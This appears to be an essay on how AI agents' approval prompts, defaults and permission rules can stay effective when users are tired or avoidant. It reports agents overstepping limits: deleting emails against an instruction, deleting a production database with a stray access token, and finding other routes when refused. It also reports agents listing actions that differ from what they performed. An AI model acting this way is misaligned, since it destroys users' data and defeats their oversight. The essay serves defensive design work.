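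Work at unusual hours may be growing, though. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that after developers at one company adopted AI, the share of their activity more than five hours from their usual time rose from 7% to 11%. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone worked. Accepting a line of code is a much smaller step than giving an agent access to a server, and the programmer can delete the line a moment later. These data give deployers no good reason to treat evening approvals as a sign of avoidance.

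### The case for handing over dull work

Delegating disliked work can improve oversight. Someone who spends an evening typing in receipts may have little patience left to check the totals, but if an agent does the typing, they can start with the totals. People also do boring work badly, so if an agent makes fewer copying errors than a resentful human would, the result may be better even if the person checks it less carefully.

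Tasks people dislike are often also low-risk. Renaming files, formatting references and sorting old newsletters are dull partly because little depends on them. Ghia and colleagues suggest using how pointless a task feels as a guide to how much autonomy an agent should have.

In the researchers' own examples, tasks with high scores for pointlessness included processing loan applications and preparing legal documents. A clerk may feel that her part in a loan application is a formality, but a mistake can lose the applicant a house. The researchers acknowledge that such tasks may serve compliance or accountability. How a task feels to the person doing it is a reasonable guide to whether she would like to hand it over, but how much access the agent should have depends on what would happen if it went wrong.

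People also don't necessarily use the attention they save by delegating to check the work. In the study by Ma and colleagues, people who delegated more finished more of the analysis but were more likely to produce an invalid one. The data didn't record who had left the company, so participants had to construct a substitute measure and then predict it. In 11 of the 20 finished notebooks, they used the same information for both steps, which made the predictions look far better than they were. The study had few participants, and its half-hour limit probably made them more tempted to accept whatever looked complete, so the result is a reason for caution rather than a general estimate.

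Handing over dull work is therefore most likely to help when it is separate from the part of the job that matters. For example, an agent could type up receipts and then stop so the person can approve the totals. If the agent also files the tax return, the person can't use the attention they saved to check the totals first.

### Warning signs

A deployer can check logs for behaviour that avoidance would produce, although logs don't record dread itself. One such behaviour is a long delay followed by a rush before a deadline, which both present bias and procrastination predict. In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025), writers were more willing to delegate when time was short, and one described AI as helpful for "something super last minute". Two students interviewed for *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) associated deadline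 pressure with thinking less for themselves or relying more on AI. Time pressure alone could explain these accounts, so the delay before the rush is a better sign of avoidance than the rush itself.

| What the deployer can observe | Why avoidance could cause it | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A user grants broad access near a deadline, after leaving the task untouched for weeks | She put the task off, and full access is now the quickest way to finish | She was waiting for information |
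| A user hands over a whole mailbox or folder when she normally selects items | Selecting items would mean looking at them | The agent needs all of it |
| A user accepts the result without opening the source material | The source contains what she wanted to avoid | She already knows the material |
| A finished result stays unopened for days | Opening it would end the relief | Nothing depends on it yet |
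| A user repeatedly moves a safeguard to the next day | Each day she expects to act tomorrow | The safeguard isn't worth its cost |

Each sign means more when the deployer compares the same person's behavior across different kinds of jobs. If a user opens the source documents for most jobs but never for complaints, that suggests they dislike handling complaints more strongly than a low rate of opening documents overall would. The jobs compared should have similar stakes and length, since people reasonably check small jobs less.

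Even detailed behavioral signals only modestly predict when people will switch roles with an AI. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025), 21 chess players shared each move with an AI. One partner chose the type of piece and the other chose the move, and players could swap roles every turn. A model that predicted swaps from players' gaze and the state of the game scored 0.56, on a scale where guessing would score 0.39 and perfect prediction would score 1. Deployers will usually have much less informative data than gaze recordings.

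False alarms will also be common if unchecked avoidance is rare. Suppose it accounts for 100 of 1,000 handovers, and a warning sign appears in 60% of those and 15% of the rest. The sign will then flag 60 real cases and 135 others, so about two-thirds of its flags will be wrong. That is accurate enough to justify checking the agent's work again before it goes out, but not to justify accusing anyone of avoidance.

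## Deciding how often to ask for approval

A designer usually can't tell whether a user is tired, bored or avoiding something, but can decide how often the agent stops to ask for approval. Each request takes some of the user's attention, and a user who has reviewed many harmless commands may have little left for a dangerous one.

### When a check is worth the effort

For a single request, a check is worthwhile when:

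chance the action is harmful × chance the check catches it × loss avoided > effort of checking

Suppose an agent asks to run a script, and one such script in 500 does damage. If a careful reading reveals the problem 80% of the time and catching it saves $2,000, reading the script is worth 1/500 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $3.20 on average. A user who would pay at most $2 to avoid the reading does it. At the end of a long day she may be willing to pay $4 to avoid it, so she skips it. Both choices are right by her own reckoning, and her view of the risk hasn't changed.

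Present bias makes her give up sooner, because the effort comes now and the loss comes later. With β = 0.7, as in the earlier examples, the $3.20 feels like $2.24, and even slight tiredness could stop her from checking. She may also bear only part of the loss. If her employer would pay all but $200, the check is worth only 32 cents to her.

The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed described a similar calculation. They said they checked more when a task was important, and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had done well before. But people can misjudge the quantities in this calculation. In the main experiment, 36 programmers readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and others misread the evidence of it. If reading the script reveals the problem only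 20% of the time, the check is worth 80 cents, which is less than the $2 it costs even a fresh user.

### Why costly attention leads to approval

Users can also glance at a command or read half of it. Economists model such partial attention with rational inattention, a theory in which people decide how much to learn before they choose, because learning takes effort. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) defines the unit cost of information as the payoff a person gives up for each unit she acquires. If this cost is zero, she finds out which option is better and picks it. As it rises, she learns less and relies more on what she already believed. A user who sees a permission prompt already believes that the command is harmless, so she approves it.

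For two options, the paper credits the formula to Matějka and McKay (2015). Applied to a permission prompt, it becomes:

ln(odds of approving this request) = ln(odds of approving requests in general) + (*V*approve − *V*refuse) / λ

Here *V* is the payoff from each answer and λ is the unit cost of information. The general odds reflect the user's expectations, and the difference in payoffs reflects the merits of this request. A higher λ reduces the effect of the merits on the user's answer.

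For example, a user who approves 97% of requests has general odds of approval of about 32 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 32 is about 3.5. Suppose refusing a dangerous command is better than approving it by 6 units. If λ is 1, the log odds of approval are 3.5 − 6 = −2.5, so she approves the command about 7% of the time. If tiredness doubles λ, this rises to 62%, and if tiredness triples λ, to 81%.

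This example keeps her general approval rate fixed at 97%, but in the full theory that rate also adjusts. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (2017) points out that the probability of choosing some options can fall to zero, so that people no longer consider them. A user who no longer considers refusing approves every command, however alarming, because she has stopped looking. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, finds the same tendency towards habitual choices in a model where people are also unsure what each option involves, as users often are with commands.

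In the theory's best field test, Andersson and colleagues used it to predict that tired nurses would fall back on their usual ratings, but they found no such shift. The theory is still useful for thinking about design because it implies that users' habits depend on which requests they usually see. If a fair share of requests deserve refusal, users can no longer safely approve them without looking.

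### A reviewer with limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled what happens when each request makes the reviewer less reliable. He labelled 125 actions by coding agents, such as installing a package or deleting a folder, as safe or dangerous. An automated guard gave each one a risk score. Actions below a threshold ran without review, and the guard escalated the rest to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action on review number ℓ was:

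*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews before reliability starts to fall. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by 0.02 per review, to 0.5 at the 50th, and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th.

The guard should escalate enough actions that dangerous ones don't run without review, but not so many that harmless requests tire the reviewer before the dangerous ones arrive. Turan varied the escalation threshold to find the best balance.

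| Capacity *C* | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Asking about everything was worse in each case. But Turan assumed the decline in reliability rather than measuring it in people, and he acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. He also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

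The percentages also depend heavily on his set of actions. Two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary work, so 64% is not a sensible target for a real product. Their order also seems to have mattered. If the dangerous actions had been evenly spread, the formula would let through about 52% of them under full escalation with *C* = 25, instead of 57%.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues' *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026). They trained an AI system to decide which images to classify itself and which to pass to a simulated person, who warms up and then tires. Sharing the images worked better than giving them all to the AI or all to the person when the simulated people tired noticeably, but not when they stayed accurate. The case for rationing requests therefore depends on how steeply real reviewers'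 accuracy declines. Zhang and colleagues cite data on mammogram readers whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, a much gentler decline than Turan's.

### How much fewer prompts can help

We can apply the same reasoning to the catch rates Anthropic measured. Suppose a user receives 100 prompts, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If she catches 17% of the dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the next 50, she catches 11% overall.

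Suppose a filter sends her only 10 of the 100 prompts, but these include 90% of the dangerous ones. With so few prompts, she keeps her early-session catch rate of 17%, so she catches 0.9 × 17%, or about 15%, of all the dangerous commands. That is an improvement, but the other 85% still run, including the 10% she never sees. Even a perfect filter would only raise the share she catches to 17%.

The filter must also be good at identifying dangerous commands. If it picked 50 of the 100 prompts at random, she would catch only 8.5% of the dangerous commands, fewer than if it had sent her all 100. In this example, a filter that sends her at most 50 prompts must include at least 65% of the dangerous commands for her to catch as many as she would without it.

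All of this assumes that the prompts themselves cause the decline, which Anthropic's data can't show. If the user's catch rate is 11% throughout the session, the filter lowers her overall rate to about 10%. Filtering can also do slight harm when the decline is gentle. A reviewer whose catch rate falls steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 prompts catches 72% on average, but would catch only about 70% with the filter. A team can cut prompts to save time, but it should measure its own reviewers' decline before claiming that fewer prompts make the agent safer.

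Filtering could also help more than the example suggests, because users may read more carefully when more of the prompts they see are dangerous. If one prompt in 100 was dangerous before filtering, about 9 in 100 are dangerous afterwards, so each check is about nine times as useful. More careful reading could help explain why players caught so many threats in the browser game that Wauters analysed. Nobody appears to have tested whether filtering makes users read more carefully in ordinary work.

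A filter may still send more requests than people can handle on a busy day. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a maximum load for each reviewer, depending on risk level and time period. Automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large impact. If requests exceed the limit, the system slows down, pauses less important agents or brings in more reviewers. A team can find its limit by planting errors and checking at what load reviewers start to catch a smaller share of them.

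### Lessons from alerts in medicine

Doctors and nurses have had a similar problem for years. Their software warns them about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests, and dismissing the message is usually the quickest way to continue. Clinicians override more than 90% of medication alerts in some systems, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Many of these overrides are justified, so the override rate is as hard to interpret as an approval rate.

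In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations for why clinicians override alerts. One was overload, meaning too many messages and too few useful ones. The other was desensitization, meaning that clinicians get used to an alert over time. They analysed 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York.

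For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept each one. At that rate, an extra reminder can reduce the total number accepted. A clinician who receives three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them accepts 0.6 per visit. A fourth reminder would lower the acceptance rate to 14%, and she would accept only 0.56. This is the closest that real data come to Turan's curve, but the study compared different clinicians rather than varying the number of reminders at random. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, although the researchers adjusted for how many illnesses the patients had.

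Acceptance also fell with repetition. It was 10% lower when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was five percentage points higher. Clinicians who dismissed a reminder the first time dismissed 88% of its repeats, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. Dismissing a repeat may be reasonable if nothing about the patient has changed.

The number of patients and visits made no difference, but these were yearly totals, so they are weak evidence of how clinicians respond at the end of a long day.

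Ancker and colleagues also found no sign of desensitization. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one of the six new reminders they followed. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and many patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by then. But six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, especially among clinicians who already received thousands a year. The researchers also cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

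Newer work mostly supports sending fewer and more relevant alerts, but the evidence is weak. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift overrode more of them than those who received fewer than 10. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and could not establish the cause. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that one medical centre sent an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. Acceptance improved after a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%. But removing alerts that everyone dismissed would improve acceptance even if nobody read more carefully.

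The timing of requests matters too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. But *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not.

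The most useful lesson for agents is not to ask for the same approval twice. A developer who has approved a test command shouldn't have to approve it again while the command and the files it runs are unchanged. If either changes, the agent should ask again and show the difference.

### Asking about an action, a batch or a plan

A designer can also change how much work each request covers. A request to approve a single action comes before any damage, but may not contain the evidence the user needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called "report.csv", then asks to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who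 doesn't know what is in the file.

In their experiment, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Each person used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 10% | 23 seconds |
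| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 13% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but the difference between the last two prompts was small enough to be due to chance. Participants saw far more unsafe requests than users normally do, so the comparison between prompts is more informative than the error rates.

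Better prompts are longer and take more attention. In ten minutes, someone working at the median speeds could answer about 37 short prompts or 18 longer ones. If all the requests were unsafe, they would catch about 17 with the short prompts and 14 with the longer ones. The longer prompts therefore work well for reviewing the few requests that a filter picks out, but poorly when there are many requests to review.

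*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses when an agent should stop so the user can check a batch of completed steps. Frequent stops waste time on steps that went well, but with rare stops, the user has more steps to search through after an error and the agent has more to redo. If each step is right 90% of the time, a batch of 3 steps is entirely right 73% of the time, but a batch of 10 only 35% of the time. More accurate agents therefore need fewer stops.

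In an experiment with 48 people, reviewing the work at the points the model chose cut task time by 13.5% compared with a single review at the end. Each review also took 38% less time, because people had fewer steps to consider. The savings came mainly on tasks where the error occurred early. When the error occurred late, the extra reviews made the task 4.5% slower.

Zhou and colleagues counted time as the only burden. Their participants had good reason to check for errors, because they met one in six of seven trials, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a tired person would bother. The researchers also assumed that the agent could redo faulty steps, but redoing a step doesn't help if it deleted the only copy of a file. They suggest compulsory stops before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

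Batches can also hide mistakes. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with serious effects. Batches should therefore be short, and reviews should start with what changed, not with everything the agent did.

Users approve a plan before the work starts, when they may be fresher and can still change the agent's direction easily. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, though not necessarily because they have spotted a danger. Dhanorkar describes developers drafting plans with an agent and supplying partial solutions, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".

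The weakness of a plan is that the agent may not follow it. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that agents stayed within the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked to do. Agents also look for another way to proceed when a user refuses permission. Users can't rely on an agent's own description of its work to detect departures from the plan. In early tests by Zhou and colleagues, the most common error was a mismatch between the action an agent listed and the one it carried out. In one case, the agent listed a click on 4 July but had selected 9 July. Users should therefore compare the plan with a record made by the software that runs the actions.

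| What the user approves | Main advantage | Main weakness | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | The user can stop it before it runs | Many requests, each with little context | Rare actions that are hard to undo |
| A batch of completed steps | Fewer interruptions, and the user sees how steps combine | Damage may already have happened | Reversible work, or work on a copy |
| A plan | The user can correct the goal early | The agent may depart from it | The start of a long or unfamiliar job |

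A job such as Grigorev's cleanup could use all three. He would approve a plan that limits deletions to the duplicates, then review each batch of changes on a copy of the infrastructure. The agent would stop for individual approval only before deleting something on the live system. The approval prompt should show that the command will delete the live course platform's database, not just display "terraform destroy", which looked logical to him at the time.

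## Choosing permissions before the work begins

With plans, batches and single prompts, the user has to decide during the job, when she may be tired. She could make some of these decisions earlier, perhaps on a Monday morning, and let them determine what the agent can do at 11 p.m. on Wednesday. A default can set permissions in advance without any effort from her, because it applies unless she chooses another setting. A commitment device, such as a rule she can't loosen until the next day, requires her to choose, but it still holds when she later changes her mind.

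### Defaults for people who never change the settings

Researchers agree that defaults can influence choices but disagree about how much. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any. The meta-analysis, by Mertens and colleagues, combined 447 results and found an average effect of *d* = 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data and estimated a corrected average of 0.04. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, which include defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when they used only the most precise result from each study. They considered the evidence for this category inconclusive.

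*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also found a corrected average near zero, but named defaults as an exception. The meta-analysis it cites for this covered 58 studies with 73,675 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Ten of the studies found no significant effect, and two found that people avoided the default. The meta-analysis also corrected for missing studies, which raised the estimate to 0.80, but such corrections are unreliable when results vary this much.

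Replication Index objects that both reanalyses assume a symmetric spread of effects. Under that assumption, an average near zero implies that almost as many nudges backfire as work. The data would fit equally well if most nudges had small effects and a few had large ones. A deployer can therefore expect defaults to matter, but shouldn't count on an effect of any particular size.

None of this research concerned agents, and a permission default may have less influence than the defaults studied because changing it can bring immediate relief. When prompts were the default in Claude Code, a quarter of interactive sessions still started in bypass mode. It is also unclear whether tired people keep defaults because changing them takes effort. In the 58 studies, defaults had more influence when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but not when they were harder to change. Users may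 therefore treat a vendor's default as advice about what is safe.

### Locking in a decision

The best-known field test of a commitment device concerned savings. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that locked their money until a date or savings total they chose. Although the account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, 202 clients (28.4%) opened it. After a year, average savings had risen by 81 percentage points more among all 710 clients, including those who declined, than in the control group.

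The bank allowed exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but the client had to bring documents. Nobody used them in the first six months. An emergency exception therefore doesn't have to undermine a commitment if using it takes some paperwork.

The average includes many failures. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2015) notes that half of the 202 clients made no deposits after the first, and that only 6 of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within a year. In John's own experiment, people promised to make regular deposits and chose their own penalty for stopping. The offer of this contract raised savings about four times as much as the offer of a simple lock on withdrawals. But 80% of those who signed up chose the smallest penalty allowed, and 55% broke the contract and paid the penalty. John attributes this to people choosing commitments too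 weak to overcome self-control problems they only partly understand.

Some people may also sign up without wanting the restriction. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts that rewarded them for going to the gym more often, and others that rewarded them for going less often. About half of those who took a contract to go more often also took one to go less often.

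If permissions work like savings, an optional lock would protect only a minority of users, and many of them would choose one that is too weak. Defaults would have to protect everyone else.

### When users write their own rules

Ting Yan ran the most direct test with an AI agent, in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In August 2026, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. It attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. They included attempts to buy a $25 lounge pass, read bank transactions and announce the trip publicly.

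| Arrangement | People | Who decided | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | The participant, 18 times | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | A model let 8 actions run and referred 10 to the participant | 53.9% |
| Standing rules | 35 | The participant's rules, with 10.9 prompts on average | 39.6% |

People in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information.

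After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that the rule-writers' rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than that of the group with automated review. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The second is weak evidence of how well automated reviewers block actions, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who did all the blocking.

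The rules offered little protection because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. The group faced 245 overreach actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 came back as prompts, and participants approved 133 of them (67%). People who reviewed each action individually let through only 40% of their overreach actions.

An "ask" rule does not commit the user to anything, because it leaves her later choices as open as before. At 11 p.m. she gets the same prompt she would have received without the rule, and has only her remaining attention to deal with it. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants which kinds of action the assistant should never take. "Ask" rules later returned 56 such actions to the people who had objected to them, and they approved 24. They may have had good reasons to reconsider, but their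 rules did not hold them to their earlier answers.

"Never" rules worked well where the job didn't need the forbidden action. The ten people who chose "never" for private information blocked 20 overreach actions and no requested ones, because none of the requested work required it. Yan's counts imply that the other six "never" rules, which covered money, messages and deletion, blocked 11 overreach actions but also 11 requested ones. If everyone had chosen "never" for private information, the group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%, without blocking any more requested work.

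The experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved so much. Part of the reason may be that careful people chose "never", leaving less careful people to answer the prompts. It can't be the whole reason, because 60% of this group's overreaching actions ran, even counting those the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may also have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't test this.

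The three arrangements also differed in several ways, including when people decided, how much each decision covered and how many prompts they saw, so Yan did not isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. The four categories were very broad, so some people may have chosen "ask" because neither firm answer fitted.

The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan assigned the first 100 people at random, then placed all later recruits in the rules group. Of those first 100, the analysis included only 16 people in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the other groups. Chance would rarely produce such an uneven split if people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, so more people may have quit when they had to write rules. In this smaller sample, the rule-writers blocked 25 points less overreach than people who approved each action.

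Yan did not make anyone tired, and participants started work within minutes of writing their rules. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether rules people write while rested help them later, when they are tired. But it suggests that most people won't write firm rules just because an interface lets them.

### Rules that hold until morning

These findings suggest five design rules, each of which has drawbacks.

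**Defaults should be safe for someone who never opens the settings, including when nobody answers a prompt.** In auto mode and bypass mode, the terminal version of Claude Code asks before deleting a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, and refuses the command if the user doesn't respond within two minutes. Defaults should also let routine work proceed, because people who need more access than a strict default allows may switch to the loosest setting instead of adjusting one rule. A new default doesn't affect people who have already chosen another setting. When Anthropic changed the default in August 2026, it kept users' existing choices, though it asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch.

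**A few firm "never" rules** suit actions that the job doesn't need and that would be hard to undo. Yan's results show that broad rules can block useful work, so a ban on paying new accounts is less disruptive than a ban on all spending. But narrow rules leave gaps. An agent that can't pay a new supplier might still buy the wrong thing from an existing one.

A limit stated in conversation is weaker than a permission rule. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's automated reviewer treats "don't push" as a boundary, but the user can lift it with another message. The boundary can also disappear when the program shortens a long conversation to save space.

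**Users should be able to tighten a rule immediately but have to wait to loosen it.** Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2022) tested a similar arrangement on smartphones. People could set daily time limits for their apps, and could usually get more time only after a delay. The study had 1,933 participants (Hamilton Project, *Digital addiction*, 2026), and access to the limits substantially reduced social media use.

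Delaying any change that loosens a rule helps against present bias because it removes the immediate reward for making the change. For example, if full access starts tomorrow, granting it saves the user no effort tonight.

Claude Code already makes one permission easier to tighten than to loosen. When the agent first tries to read a file outside the project in auto mode, the user can block all such reads, in this and later sessions, with one choice. To lift the block, she has to edit her settings files and restart any running sessions. But the same prompt lets her permanently allow these reads with one choice, so a user who is tired when it appears can still grant too much.

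A delay also holds up people who have a good reason to loosen a rule. An engineer repairing a server at 3 a.m. can't wait until nine. As with the bank's documented exceptions, users should have a way to make exceptions in an emergency, such as asking a colleague who can approve the change immediately. Another option is to require confirmation from a second device. This is faster than waiting but offers less protection, because a tired user probably has her phone beside her. It would work better if the device were at the office.

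**Grants should expire** when the job ends or at a fixed time, so that a permission the user grants while tired doesn't last for months. Claude Code does this when a user lets it edit its own configuration folder for one session. But each renewal is another prompt. Ten grants that expire every working day produce 50 renewals a week, which users would soon approve out of habit. If they expire monthly, there are only two or three renewals a week, and the program can collect them into one list for the user to review one morning. A grant for a scheduled job should last until the job finishes, or the work may be left half done.

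**The prompt should not include an "always allow" button.** The button lets the user permanently stop being asked just when she is most annoyed. Claude Code goes further if the user started the session with bypass mode available, because she can then approve a plan and turn off further prompts for that session in one step. But if each approval covers only one request, she may have to answer the same question all evening. The program can avoid this by not asking again about unchanged commands, and can wait until morning to propose any broader permission. Yan suggests that after the user repeatedly approves messages to one person, the system could propose a rule for that recipient only.

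### An email and payments agent

Suppose a freelance designer gives an agent access to her email and business account. On Monday at 9 a.m. she sets these rules, which the email and payment services enforce:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Draft replies and sort client mail | Allow |
| Email an existing contact | Allow, after ten minutes in which she can cancel |
| Email a new address | Ask |
| Pay a known account up to $200, and no more than $500 a day in total | Allow until 6 p.m. on Friday |
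| Pay a known account more than this | Ask |
| Pay a new account | Never |
| Open family or medical mail | Never |

She can tighten any rule immediately. If she loosens one, the change takes effect at 9 a.m. the next day, and only if she confirms it then.

At 11 p.m. on Wednesday, the designer gets an email from a supplier with new bank details and a request for $1,800 by midnight. If she pays late, she will owe a $40 fee. The agent prepares the payment, but the rule on new accounts blocks it. The designer opens the settings and changes "never" to "allow". The program records her request, displays a notice that the change can't take effect before 9 a.m., and offers to save the payment as a draft. She can still log in to her bank and pay the supplier herself, because the rules restrict only the agent. If the email makes her suspicious, she can cut off the agent's access to the account at once.

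In the morning, the program shows her the request next to the supplier's email. She calls the supplier on the number from an old invoice. If the new details are genuine, she adds that one account, keeps the general ban and pays the late fee. If they are fake, the delay has saved her $1,800.

The delay isn't always worth the $40 it costs. Suppose she would catch every fake request in the morning and none at night. Waiting then saves money on average if more than about 2.2% of such requests are fake. For a $300 invoice, more than 13% would have to be fake. So she might reasonably change "never" to "ask" for small payments to new accounts, even though she knows she may approve some of them carelessly.

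### Paternalism and the escape to bypass mode

The designer may resent all this at 11 p.m. It is her money, and her earlier decision isn't necessarily wiser, since she now knows about an invoice she hadn't seen on Monday.

People also differ in how much they need such restrictions. Brookings' *Digital addiction* reports that self-control problems add an average of 48 minutes a day to people's social media use, but less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than an hour for 32%. A limit that helps the second group mostly gets in the way of the first. Even optional restrictions can do harm. Carrera and colleagues estimate that offering their gym contracts left people worse off overall.

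The objection is weaker when the user chose the rule herself, can change it any morning and can still do the task by hand. It applies much more strongly to a vendor that imposes a delay on everyone, since most of the bank's clients turned down a lock when they had the choice. Vendors should therefore let people decline the delay when they set up the agent, and ask them again from time to time. Brookings suggests something similar for phones, with regular prompts to consider setting limits.

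Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, so a restriction isn't paternalistic when somebody else would bear the loss. A company that stops an employee from giving customers' records to an agent, for example, is protecting the customers.

A more practical worry is that strict rules will push people to bypass mode, as frequent prompts can. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were driving its engineers to skip permission checks entirely. Suppose strict rules halve the harm among users who keep them, but harm doubles among those who switch to bypass mode. The rules would then reduce total harm only if fewer than a third of users switched.

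In Claude Code, people who switch at least keep their deny rules. An administrator can disable bypass mode, but employees may then move the work to a personal account, where the company can't see it. It is usually safer to have few firm rules and fix the ones that annoy people. A team can count how often users ask to loosen each rule, and how many still want the change the next morning. If most do, the rule is probably too strict. If most don't, the delay may be preventing decisions they would regret, although some will have changed their minds only because they had already done the task by hand.

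## Limiting the damage when nobody is watching

With her rules in place, the freelance designer still has to make some decisions at 11 p.m. If she approves every request without reading it, the agent could send a client's files to a new address or keep paying the same supplier until the account is empty.

A deployer can design for an inattentive user from the start by assuming that she approves every request without reading it, then working out the worst that could happen. Anthropic's testers approved about 86% of the dangerous commands they saw, so this assumption is only slightly too pessimistic. If she never reads them, approval prompts offer no protection, and the deployer has to limit how much harm a single bad action can do.

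### An inbox and a database

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to shorten the conversation to keep going, and it lost her instruction in the process. The agent then deleted hundreds of emails.

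Yue saw this happening and sent messages ordering the agent to stop (Krebs on Security, 2026). Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes her saying she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer.

She was paying attention, so a more alert user might have done no better. The only thing stopping the agent from deleting emails was an instruction in its conversation. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* cites the case to show that such an instruction isn't necessarily an enforced limit. The agent only had to make suggestions, so it could have worked with permission to read mail but not delete it. That limit would have held even after the instruction was lost. Afterwards, the agent saved a "hard rule" in its memory to get explicit approval first, but this was just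 another instruction.

Two months later, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that an agent was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it worked for everything in the account. The agent deleted the production database with one request, in nine seconds.

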